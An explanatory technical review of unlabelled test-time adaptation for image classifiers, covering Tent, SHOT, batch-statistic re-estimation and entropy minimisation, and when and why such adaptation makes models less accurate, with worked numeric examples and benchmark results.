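# When test-time adaptation without labels makes a model less accurate

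## What test-time adaptation is and what counts as harm

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, on inputs that have no labels. Researchers developed it for models that have to work on data unlike their training data. For example, engineers might train an image classifier on clean, labelled photographs and then use it with a roadside camera. In fog, or at dusk when the sensor gets noisy, the pictures no longer resemble the training set and the classifier makes more mistakes. Nobody is there to label the new pictures, but even without labels they contain some information about what has changed. An adaptation method uses that information to adjust the model as it runs.

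The adjustment often helps, but it can also make the classifier less accurate than it would have been without it, and without labels the classifier's owners may not find out.

The source model is the classifier as it was at the end of training. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Fog and noise are examples of covariate shift, which Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) define in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* as a change in the distribution of inputs that does not change the probability of each label given the input. Fog changes how a lorry looks, but the correct label is still "lorry".

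Much of the evidence on adaptation comes from two test sets for this kind of shift, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and fog, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 conditions. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions and severity levels to the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

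ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, correctly classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet pictures but only about 18% at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, according to Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) in *Tempora*. For the two corruptions in the roadside example, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) measured accuracies of 24.4% in fog and 2.2% under Gaussian noise in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*. Schneider and colleagues report a much higher average of 39.2% for a ResNet-50 over all five severities, so an ImageNet-C figure is hard to interpret without knowing the severity.

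### Four ways to update a model without labels

Without labels, an adaptation method needs some other quantity to correct or improve. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) treats entropy minimisation, pseudo-labelling and auxiliary self-supervision as separate families. Tent and many later methods also include a simpler correction that changes no learned parameters.

That repair concerns batch normalisation, a type of layer found in many image networks. The layer takes each feature (roughly, the strength of one learned pattern), subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Ordinarily, μ and σ come from the training photographs. Fog changes the typical strength of many features, so the old μ and σ no longer normalise them correctly, and every later layer receives values outside the range it was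 trained on.

To re-estimate the batch statistics, the method passes a batch of test images through the network, computes the mean and variance of each feature over that batch, and normalises with those values in place of the stored ones. There is no gradient and no training step. A version called AdaBN dates from 2016. In 2020 Schneider and colleagues applied the idea to corrupted images and added a way to mix old and new statistics:

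μ = N/(N + n) × μ(source) + n/(N + n) × μ(test)

Here n is the number of test images and N is a setting that acts like a number of imaginary training images; the variance follows the same rule. With N = 16, even one test image improved the ResNet-50. With N = 0, which discards the training statistics, the adapted model needed about eight images before it overtook the source model. Given a large enough sample, average accuracy over all severities rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The paper also contains an early case of harm. For a very large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, re-estimation raised the benchmark's error score from 45.7 to 47.3. (The score divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network.)

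Entropy minimisation goes further and changes learned parameters. Entropy measures how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

Suppose the roadside classifier has three classes: car, lorry and bus. With natural logarithms, predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, while 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. Equal probabilities give the maximum, 1.10, and complete certainty gives zero. The formula contains no term for the true class, so putting 0.90 on the wrong class gives the same entropy as putting it on the right one.

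The best-known method of this family is Tent. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) proposed it after observing that a classifier's more confident predictions on corrupted images tend to be correct more often.

1. Before the first batch, discard the stored training statistics and freeze every parameter except the scales γ and shifts β of the normalisation layers. These make up less than 1% of the model.
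2. Pass a batch through the network, computing each layer's mean and variance from that batch.
3. Output the predictions.
4. Compute the entropy of those predictions and move γ and β one gradient step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

The gradient step comes after the prediction, so it can help or harm only later batches. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Alfarra and colleagues found that new batch statistics alone raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 24.4% to 47.9% in fog and from 2.2% to 15.1% under Gaussian noise. Tent raised it to 57.3% and 28.7%, respectively. Wang and colleagues, who introduced Tent, reported that it lowered accuracy from 28.7% to 20.2% when they adapted a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) to photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

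A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, which the method treats as the true label. Training on it can reinforce the model's mistakes. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) gives the example of an image from the second of five classes, for which the model outputs probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Training on the top prediction pushes the model towards certainty that the image belongs to the first class, which is wrong.

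SHOT tries to obtain cleaner pseudo-labels from the test data as a whole. It splits the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, and freezes the classifier. For each class, it averages the features of all test images, weighted by their predicted probability of that class, to get a centre. It gives each image the label of the nearest centre, recomputes the centres from these labels, and assigns the labels once more. It then trains the feature extractor on a loss with three parts: the entropy of each prediction, a penalty when the average prediction is uneven across classes, and the mismatch between the predictions and the pseudo-labels. It refreshes the labels after every pass through the data, for up to 15 passes. The procedure is offline because it needs the whole test set in advance, though later benchmarks also run SHOT batch by batch.

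The second part of the loss, the evenness penalty, made a large difference on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles. The source model averaged 60.2% accuracy. Entropy minimisation alone lowered this to 55.5%, while entropy minimisation with the evenness penalty reached 70.5% and the full method 71.8%. On the paper's two other object datasets, entropy minimisation alone improved on the source model.

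Training on an auxiliary self-supervised task is the oldest of the three gradient-based approaches. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses rotation prediction as the task. The program turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. This needs no human labels because the program sets the angle itself. The network has a shared feature extractor with one branch for the object class and another for the angle, both trained together on the original labelled data. When a test image arrives, the method makes randomly altered copies of it, updates the shared extractor to predict their rotations better, and then classifies the image with the updated extractor and the unchanged object branch. The hope is that features that help predict rotation in fog also help recognize objects in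 fog.

That paper also shows the difference between episodic and online adaptation. Its standard version is episodic. It takes ten gradient steps on one image, makes its prediction and then restores the source parameters, so a bad update affects only that image. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the result, so bad updates stay in the model along with whatever it has learned correctly. Tent is online by default. Some benchmark papers use "episodic" more loosely, for a model that adapts online within one corruption and returns to its source parameters before the next.

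### What counts as harm

Adaptation does harm when the adapted model is less accurate than the source model on the same data. For a fair comparison, both models must have had the same training before adaptation. Sun and colleagues changed how they trained their network, which alone cut its error on clean CIFAR-10 from 8.9% to 8.1% before any adaptation. Someone who compared their adapted model with the ordinary network would credit adaptation with a gain that came from training. Comparing a method only with its rivals doesn't show whether it does harm, since it can beat them and still do worse than no adaptation.

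The term "model collapse" also varies in meaning. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, use it for any fall in accuracy below that of the source model. It usually means that a model gives one or a few outputs whatever the input.

Papers most often report the mean change in accuracy over all conditions. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran Tent on every condition of CIFAR-10-C and found an average gain of 13.29 percentage points. Tent did worse than the source model in six of the 75 conditions: the three mildest levels of brightness and the mildest level each of fog, contrast and defocus blur. The source model was already at least 90% accurate in all six. These losses don't show in the mean because the gains on noise corruptions, about 28 points on average,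 are so much larger. The mean also gives every condition equal weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption in terms of how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their benchmark score is a plain average over corruption types. For a camera exposed to light mist every week and severe noise once a year, the balance of gain and loss would be different.

The share of conditions harmed reveals such cases. It was 8.0% for Tent and 9.3%, or seven conditions, for re-estimated batch statistics alone. This measure ignores the size of each loss. Tent harmed slightly fewer conditions, but where both methods did harm, Tent's losses were larger, such as 1.14 points against 0.79 at the mildest brightness level. The share also depends on which conditions a study includes. None of the harmed conditions had a severity above three, so a study limited to the highest severity, as many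 are, would have found no harm from either method.

A third measure, the negative flip rate, is the share of all images that the source model got right and the adapted model gets wrong. It counts new mistakes, many of which an average gain in accuracy can hide. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined it for replacing an old classifier with a new one, where users notice when something that used to work stops working. If adaptation corrects errors on 20 of 100 foggy images and introduces errors on 12 others, accuracy rises by eight points and the negative flip rate is 12%.

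The negative flip rate doesn't count the pictures that adaptation corrects, so a high rate need not mean harm. It also can't exceed the source model's accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, the ResNet-50 is right 2.2% of the time, so even a model that got every picture wrong would have a negative flip rate of only 2.2%. The rate is more useful for tracking one model over time. Sójka and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-C sequence 20 times with CoTTA, a method in which a slowly changing copy of the model supplies the pseudo-labels. The negative flip rate rose steadily with the repetitions, even though average accuracy was 52.8%, far above the source model's 18.0%.

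The last measure is the accuracy of the final adapted model on data it has not adapted to. Papers on online adaptation usually score each batch as it arrives and average over the stream, which can hide a late decline in accuracy. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) showed that entropy minimisation tends to raise accuracy for a few steps and lower it after many. A model that is right 40% of the time in the first half of a stream and 5% in the second would average 22.5%, beating a source model at 18% even though the adapted model performs badly by the end.

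Sreeram and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They gave each method one second of extra computing time per corruption, enough for about 20 batches in most cases, then froze the model and ran it on the remaining batches. Tent's accuracy was 32.1% while it adapted and 0.1% once frozen, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Four of the other five gradient-based methods also fell to 0.1%. The paper attributes these drops to the running batch statistics that the frozen models relied on, which had not had time to settle, so the drops don't prove that the updates had ruined the models. A version of SHOT without pseudo-labels, which had kept the training statistics, stayed at 32.2%. The accuracy of a final model therefore depends partly on how it was frozen. It also leaves out the predictions the model made while adapting, which are the ones that matter to many users.

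None of these measures allows a fair comparison between papers that use different settings. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 earlier methods and found that they had between one and six hyperparameters (settings that a person has to choose) and differed on whether to reset the model during adaptation. The networks and the types of shift also differed. The paper's benchmark, TTAB, puts the methods into one code library with seven datasets, which cover corruptions, changes of visual style and misleading correlations. TTAB describes each image by attributes such as its style and its label, and defines a shift as a change in how often certain values occur or in which values occur together. Its two evaluation protocols estimate the best result each method could reach, partly by using an oracle that chooses when to stop adapting on each batch from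 the true labels. This helps to separate a method's own faults from poor tuning.

### Adaptation under a time limit

Conventional tests give a method the next batch only after it has finished the last one. In deployment, data can keep arriving while the method runs, as with a roadside camera filming traffic. Alfarra and colleagues therefore proposed a test in which batches arrive at a constant rate, equal to the speed of the unadapted model. If a method is C times slower than the stream, rounded up to a whole number, it can adapt only to every C-th batch. The most recent version of the model makes predictions for the batches in between without an update.

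C was 1 for AdaBN, 3 for Tent, 54 for MEMO, which adapts to many altered copies of each image, and 810 for DDA, which cleans up each image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator). On ImageNet-C, the limit lowered Tent's average accuracy from 42.7% to 38.4%. The accuracy of SAR, a more elaborate method related to Tent, fell from 43.8% to 36.6%, while SHOT's rose slightly, from 40.1% to 40.9%. The paper's earlier version, *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, shows DDA falling from 35.6% to 18.0%, exactly the source model's accuracy, as expected for a method that is almost never applied. Under these rules, slowness can erase the gain from adaptation, but it does not by itself make a method less accurate than the source model.

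Sreeram and colleagues object that the design is too lenient in assuming that a second copy of the model can run in parallel without using extra resources, since a small device may not have room for one. They also find it too harsh in rounding up how slow a method is, so that Tent, which was 2.43 times slower than the stream on their hardware, counts as three times slower. In their version, a single model processes the stream, a buffer holds the latest batch, and any batch the model misses gets no prediction. With the stream at full speed, Tent processed 41.2% of the batches and classified 40.3% of the images in them correctly. Its accuracy over all the images that arrived was therefore 16.6%, below the source model's 18.2%. AdaBN, which adds about a millisecond per batch, reached 30.8%.

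A method breaks even in such a test only if its accuracy on the batches it handles is at least the source model's accuracy divided by the share of batches it handles. For Tent, that is about 44%. Whether falling short counts as harm depends on how much a missed picture matters. Tent was far more accurate than the source model on the pictures it did process, but a system that must respond to every picture is still worse off with it. A conventional ranking, which ignores time limits, gives little indication of this problem. CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions when time was unlimited, but it did worse than the source model in 79 of the paper's 240 timed tests.

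## Why making a model more certain can make it less accurate

Entropy is calculated without the true class, so it isn't obvious why lowering it should raise accuracy. The usual explanation depends on assumptions about the data, and when they fail, the same update can lower accuracy.

### The argument for entropy minimisation

Tent grew out of the observation that confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones. Press and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-C pictures with Gaussian noise of medium severity. The 45% of images that the source model classified correctly had an average entropy of 1.85. The average over all images was 2.84, which puts the misclassified ones at about 3.65. The tendency has many exceptions, and Tent needs it to hold on the new data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Tent as assuming that confident predictions on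 the new data are "usually correct".

The argument also assumes that inputs of the same class form clusters, with few inputs in the gaps between them. These clusters are in the network's internal features, so two photographs of lorries can be close together even if they differ in nearly every pixel. A model's predictions are uncertain near its decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. A boundary that cuts through a cluster therefore produces many uncertain predictions, and lowering the entropy tends to move the boundary into a gap.

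Suppose the roadside classifier confidently recognises most foggy lorries but wavers between "lorry" and "bus" on a few. If all the foggy lorries form one cluster, moving the boundary out of that cluster puts the uncertain cases on the same side as the confident ones. Because the confident predictions are mostly right, the classifier then labels the uncertain cases correctly.

Now suppose that fog makes the model confidently mistake most lorries for buses. Adaptation then makes it misclassify the few lorries that it had still classified correctly, with low confidence. Accuracy also suffers if foggy lorries and foggy buses share a cluster, because no gap separates them. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) found that a distribution shift can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation starts, and that entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong grouping.

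The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, in which some training examples have labels and the rest do not. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, started from a negative result. When a classifier models only the probability of each label given the input, standard maximum-likelihood fitting gets no information from unlabelled examples. They become useful only if the modeller assumes something about how inputs relate to labels. Earlier theory had shown that unlabelled examples become less informative as the classes overlap more, so Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes overlap little, and used entropy to express this. Their classifier maximises:

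(log-likelihood of the labelled examples) − λ × (entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled examples)

The setting λ determines how much weight the assumption gets. In 75 artificial set-ups with two bell-shaped clusters, one per class, the method had an average error of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same kind of classifier trained on the labelled examples alone and 10.4% for one trained with every label known. Unlabelled examples helped most where the classes barely overlapped.

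Grandvalet and Bengio then tested a case where their assumption was false. They kept the two clusters but drew the true class boundary through the middle of each, so the gap between clusters was the wrong place for a decision boundary. The method did almost exactly as well as training on labelled examples alone, because they chose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and scoring each on labelled examples held back from training. The chosen λ was nearly zero, which effectively removed the entropy term.

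Tent has no labelled examples at test time, so it lacks the likelihood term, which trains the classifier to match known answers. Without labels, there is also no way to tell that λ should be zero. The source labels influence adaptation only through the source model's parameters, which are its starting point.

*Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman and colleagues, 2003) had already shown that unlabelled examples can raise the error of a classifier that models how the inputs of each class are distributed, even where more labelled examples would lower it. The paper attributes this increase to bias, the systematic part of a model's error, which unlabelled data can make worse. If the model's assumptions about the data are wrong, fitting it to many unlabelled inputs can improve its description of the inputs while making the class boundary less accurate.

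Grandvalet and Bengio saw the same effect in a mixture model that didn't account for outliers, which made up 2% of the data. Adding unlabelled examples first lowered the model's error, then raised it as they came to outnumber the labelled ones. Entropy minimisation kept improving in that test, so the mixture-model result doesn't directly apply to it. But test-time adaptation is an extreme case of the same imbalance, with no labelled examples and an endless supply of unlabelled ones.

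### Why any prediction changes

The mathematics is simplest with two classes, positive and negative. The model computes one number for each input, the logit z, and gives the positive class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It predicts "positive" when z is above zero. The entropy of the prediction is:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives:

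dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Gradient descent with step size η subtracts η times this derivative, so the new logit is z × (1 + η p(1 − p)). The factor in brackets is always greater than one, so a nonzero logit moves further from zero and keeps its sign.

If each input had its own logit that could move independently, entropy minimisation would make every prediction more certain without changing any of them, so accuracy would stay the same. The same is true with more than two classes, because the step raises the top class's logit at least as much as any other. It also holds for training on a pseudo-label, which pushes the logit further in its current direction.

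Predictions change in practice because inputs share parameters. Tent updates scales γ and shifts β that apply to every image, so a step that makes one image's prediction more certain also changes the logits of the others.

A small example shows how making a model more certain can make it less accurate. Four inputs have logits of 2, 1, 1 and −0.5, and the only adjustable parameter is an offset added to all four. Gradient descent minimises the summed entropy with a step size of 1.

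| Step | Offset | Logits with offset | Probability of "positive" for the fourth input | Summed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2, 1, 1, −0.5 | 0.378 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.486 | 2.486, 1.486, 1.486, −0.014 | 0.496 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.106 | 3.106, 2.106, 2.106, 0.606 | 0.647 | 1.51 |

In the first step, the three positive inputs together push the offset up by 0.603 and the fourth pushes it down by 0.118, for a net change of 0.486. The fourth prediction becomes less certain, but the other three gain more certainty than it loses. In the second step, the fourth input's score crosses zero, so the model predicts "positive" for all four.

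Suppose the first three inputs are truly positive. If the fourth is positive too, adaptation has corrected a mistake and raised accuracy from 75% to 100%. If the fourth is negative, adaptation has introduced a mistake and lowered accuracy from 100% to 75%, even though every number in the table is the same as in the first case.

Each input pushes the offset with a strength equal to the size of z p(1 − p). This is zero at the decision boundary, greatest when the model gives its predicted class a probability of about 0.82, and close to zero again near complete certainty. Fairly confident inputs therefore move the offset most, whether or not the model classifies them correctly, while inputs at the boundary barely move it. The argument for entropy minimisation depends on confident inputs having this greater influence.

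A real network has thousands of scales and shifts, so it can treat different images more selectively than one offset can, but measurements on real models show little selectivity between right and wrong predictions. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) reports that tuning the prompt of an image-and-text model by entropy minimisation lowered the entropy of correct predictions by an average of 0.50 and that of incorrect ones by 0.44. This also affects calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest a related reason why Tent loses accuracy on mild corruptions. When the source model's predictions are already mostly right and confident, sharpening them further can improve little and may overshoot.

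A low final entropy also does not identify a good model. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO, a method based on Tent that also filters its inputs, five times on images with severe zoom blur, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were all between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached 34.6%, more than ten points below the best.

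### The same inputs with different labels

The four-logit example is one case of a general limit. For any source model and set of inputs, an adaptation rule that uses no labels makes the same changes whatever the true labels are. If it changes at least one prediction, accuracy falls if the source model was right about every input and rises if the adapted model is. A rule guaranteed never to lower accuracy therefore can't change any predictions, so it can't raise accuracy either.

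Deciding case by case whether to adapt doesn't get round this. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, construct two worlds in which three kinds of input occur with the same frequencies: 45%, 25% and 30%. The source model predicts "positive" only for the first kind and the adapted model only for the second. Both predict "negative" for the third. The worlds differ in how often each kind really is positive:

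| | First kind positive | Second kind positive | Third kind positive | Source model's error | Adapted model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 25% | 67.5% | 18.75% | 56.25% | 25.00% |
| World B | 75% | 31.5% | 6.25% | 21.00% | 52.75% |

Adaptation more than halves the error in world A and more than doubles it in world B, but someone who sees only inputs has the same evidence in both. If the two worlds are equally likely, any method of choosing between the models picks the worse one at least half the time, which adds an average of at least 15.6 percentage points of error. Neither a more sophisticated method nor more unlabelled inputs would help, because the inputs have the same frequencies in both worlds.

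The limit weakens gradually if the evidence differs a little between the worlds. Jhawar and Wang measure the difference by total variation (TV), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The chance of a wrong choice is at least (1 − TV)/2, or at least 40% when TV is 0.2.

Keeping the training data, which Tent discards, would not remove the problem. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which two ways of labelling the new data are both consistent with the labelled training set. A point's class depends on its horizontal position in one labelling and on its vertical position in the other. No amount of labelled training data and unlabelled new data can show which labelling is correct.

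A fall in entropy doesn't prove that adaptation has worked, because entropy can fall by the same amount whether accuracy rises or falls. This is a worst-case argument, so it doesn't establish how often minimising entropy makes a model less accurate. Tent's large average gains on ImageNet-C show that minimising entropy usually helps on corrupted photographs.

### Assumptions that settle the question

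An extra assumption helps if it excludes enough possible worlds. Jhawar and Wang give the exact condition: unlabelled evidence determines which action to take if all the worlds consistent with it share a best action. This is less demanding than recovering every label. In the four-logit example, it would be enough to know that all four inputs belong to one cluster and that most of the cluster is positive.

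Covariate shift, the assumption that each input keeps its label probabilities, is enough to determine the correct labels only for inputs like those in the training set. A training set of clear photographs contains no foggy lorries, so the model can't learn their labels from the fact that those labels haven't changed. Something else has to connect foggy lorries with clear ones, such as the assumption that they lie close together in the network's features.

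Under stronger assumptions, the labelled training data and the unlabelled new data can together determine how the new inputs and labels are distributed. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) obtains this result by assuming that the same function of the input, drawn from a restricted family, reweights the distribution of every class. It also assumes that every class still occurs in the new data and that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others.

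Related problems also require assumptions about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that one can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data only if such assumptions determine the label probabilities for that data. No single estimator works for every kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that output a short list of candidate labels with a guarantee that it includes the true one.

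Making the wrong assumption can be worse than making none. Jhawar and Wang show this with a model that has a single threshold. In one version, a measurement averages +2 for positive inputs and −2 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The classes are equally common and the threshold is at zero. When the model is in use, the overall average is +1, and a simple adaptation rule moves the threshold to +1.

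If the whole distribution has moved to the right by 1, the rule is correct and lowers the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. But the average would also be +1 under a label shift in which neither class had moved and positive inputs had risen to 75% of the total. In that case, the rule raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%. The best threshold would be −0.27, because ambiguous inputs are now more likely to be positive.

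Unlike worlds A and B, these two cases can be told apart without labels, because a histogram of the inputs would show two equal peaks in the first and two unequal peaks in the second. They look the same only if the data are reduced to their average.

Even when the distribution has shifted, the average of a small batch is a noisy estimate of how far. In this example, moving the threshold improves accuracy only if the shift exceeds about 0.5 with a batch of 20 inputs, or 0.1 with a batch of 500. For smaller shifts, noise in the estimate adds more error than the correction removes.

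Jhawar and Wang also found avoidable ambiguities of this kind in standard test sets. They paired streams containing the same CIFAR-100-C images (corrupted photographs in 100 classes) in different orders, and determined the best of five options, including no adaptation, for each stream. The best option differed in 157 of 270 pairs. Statistics that track changes along the stream can guide the choice, unlike statistics that ignore order, which are the same for both streams in a pair.

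According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), nobody can verify the assumption of covariate shift or label shift without labels from the new data. The review describes a label-free test for whether class frequencies have changed, but that test also requires assumptions.

### Clusters that form and then drift

If the argument for entropy minimisation is right, the benefit should come from images the model already classifies correctly. Press and colleagues tested this by removing those images. They took ImageNet-C images with medium Gaussian noise, adapted a model with Tent on one part of the set, and measured accuracy on another. With all images included, accuracy rose by 12.38 points. When they removed every image that the source model had classified correctly, the gain was still 10.50 points. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's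 ten most likely, it was 7.88 points.

Confident predictions may well be right more often, but most of the gain doesn't depend on them. Press and colleagues attribute the gain to changes in the embeddings, the lists of feature values that the network passes to its final layer. Entropy minimisation pulls the embeddings into tighter clusters, which can improve the features for other images of a class even when the model mislabels the images it adapts to.

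To follow the process, they ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps on ImageNet-C and two similar collections of corrupted images. They limited the analysis to 16 broad classes and took two measurements. The first, the Silhouette score, is higher when each embedding is close to its own cluster and far from the others. For the second, which they call Shift distance, they paired each class's average embedding on clean ImageNet images with a cluster of adapted embeddings and took the mean distance between the two across all pairs.

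The clusters tightened in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was later falling. During the rise, Shift distance barely changed, and the datasets whose clusters tightened most tended to gain the most accuracy (correlation 0.70). During the fall, Shift distance grew, and the datasets where it grew most tended to lose the most accuracy (correlation −0.79).

Adaptation can therefore produce tight clusters whether it succeeds or fails. Tent doesn't update the final layer, so that layer still classifies according to where each class was in training. Once a cluster has drifted far enough, the layer can confidently assign all of it to the wrong class. The evidence for this is correlational, because Press and colleagues did not test whether keeping the clusters in place would have preserved accuracy.

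They built a toy version in which the starting point could vary. It alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving both the points and the cluster centres. This resembles expectation–maximisation, a standard clustering algorithm, except that expectation–maximisation normally keeps the data fixed. The points gathered into the correct groups when the centres started near the true classes, but when the centres were displaced, the clusters looked good at first and ended up mixing points from different classes. A real model starts from its source parameters, so a severe distribution shift can amount to a bad starting point.

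CIFAR-10 is an exception. Press and colleagues cite earlier work in which Tent's accuracy had not declined after 100 million CIFAR-10 images. In their runs on CIFAR-10-C, adaptation changed only zero to five predictions per dataset on average. Good results on these ten classes are therefore weak evidence that a method is safe with 1,000 classes.

### Features that line up with the wrong class

A second geometric account looks at individual images. It builds on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, after a network has stopped making errors on its training data. The embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point. The final layer holds one list of weights per class, and each class's point comes to lie in the same direction as its weights. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that the same alignment develops for single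 training images. They measured it as:

d = ‖h/‖h‖ − w/‖w‖‖

Here h is the image's embedding and w is the weight vector of a class. Dividing each by its length leaves only its direction, so the distance d is zero when the two point the same way. During training, d between an image and its true class fell towards zero.

Chen and colleagues then measured source models on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise and with snow. Misclassified images were far from the weights of their true class and closer to those of the predicted class. The gap between the two distances widened as the corruption became more severe.

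The final layer favours the class whose weights best match the direction of the embedding, so a misclassified image will usually be closer to the wrong class than to the correct one, almost by definition. The growth of this gap with severity is more informative. At high severity, many misclassified images are too far from the correct class for a small adjustment to fix. Lowering the entropy of their predictions tends to pull them further towards the wrong class they already resemble.

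In the paper's tests at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, Tent raised the average accuracy of a vision transformer (a type of image network without batch normalisation) from 38.88% to 51.87%. But it lowered accuracy on snow from 22.15% to 17.33%, and on frost from 26.73% to 19.79%. Snow and frost were among the corruptions on which the source model was weakest, though Tent improved accuracy on glass blur, where the source model had been about as inaccurate as on snow.

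As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose NCTTA, which adds an alignment loss to entropy minimisation. For each image, it selects one or more plausible classes using the predicted probabilities and the distances d, then pulls the image's embedding towards those classes' weights. NCTTA reached 68.73% accuracy on snow and 66.46% on average. Without the alignment loss, the average fell to 53.20%. Under Gaussian noise, NCTTA also left embeddings closer to their true class's weights than Tent did.

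EATA, which leaves uncertain images out of its updates and has no alignment loss, averaged 63.91% in the same comparison, so an alignment loss isn't the only remedy. NCTTA chooses its target classes entirely from the model's own outputs and features. If a shift has moved the features of most images in a class next to another class's weights, the outputs and features can both lead NCTTA to the same wrong target.

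## Miscalibration before and after adaptation

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top prediction. Confidence is useful for ranking if it tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. It is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Confidence can have either property without the other, and entropy minimisation depends mainly on ranking.

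### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (size of bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the roadside classifier labels 100 foggy pictures. On 60 of them its average confidence is 90% and it gets 45 right, or 75%, a gap of 15 points. On the other 40 its average confidence is 60% and it gets 20 right, or 50%, a gap of 10 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points.

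A classifier that gets 65 of the 100 pictures right and assigns 65% confidence to every prediction has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which predictions are right. If it assigned 99% to every correct prediction and 95% to every wrong one, a threshold of 97% would separate them perfectly, but its ECE, computed with ten bins of equal width, would be 32.6 points.

Other measures assess how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the most confident predictions against their share of all predictions. The false positive rate is the share of correct predictions flagged as uncertain when the threshold is set to flag 95% of errors. If confidence were random, this rate would also be 95%.

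Uniform overconfidence does little damage to entropy minimisation because it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence. In the earlier example with four logits and a shared offset, doubling the logits to 4, 2, 2 and −1 makes the model more confident about every input. Adaptation still moves the fourth input across the boundary, but it takes four steps instead of two because that input starts further away and the most confident input, now close to certainty, shifts the offset less.

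Confident errors can reverse the direction of the update. For example, suppose four inputs are all truly positive and have logits of 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −1.5. The model classifies two correctly with 62% confidence and two wrongly with 82% confidence. In the first step, the wrong pair pushes the offset down by 0.447 and the correct pair pushes it up by 0.235. After two steps, all four logits are negative and accuracy falls from 50% to zero. Dividing every logit by the same number, called a temperature, can correct uniform overconfidence, but no temperature would make the model more confident on the correct pair than on the wrong pair.

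### When an entropy filter keeps the wrong images

Some methods try to make adaptation safer by excluding uncertain predictions from the updates. EATA and SAR, as configured in *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024), update only on images with entropy below 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.76 for ImageNet. Such a filter depends on the model being more confident in its correct predictions than in its errors. In the last example, a filter that kept only predictions above 70% confidence would remove both correct predictions and keep both errors.

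*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found a case like this in Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training data, the background usually matches the bird, so a model can learn to rely on the background. The paper divided the test pictures into four groups by bird and background. In the group where the source model did worst, the quarter of pictures with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of the most confident predictions showed that the correct ones relied mainly on the bird and the wrong ones more on the background.

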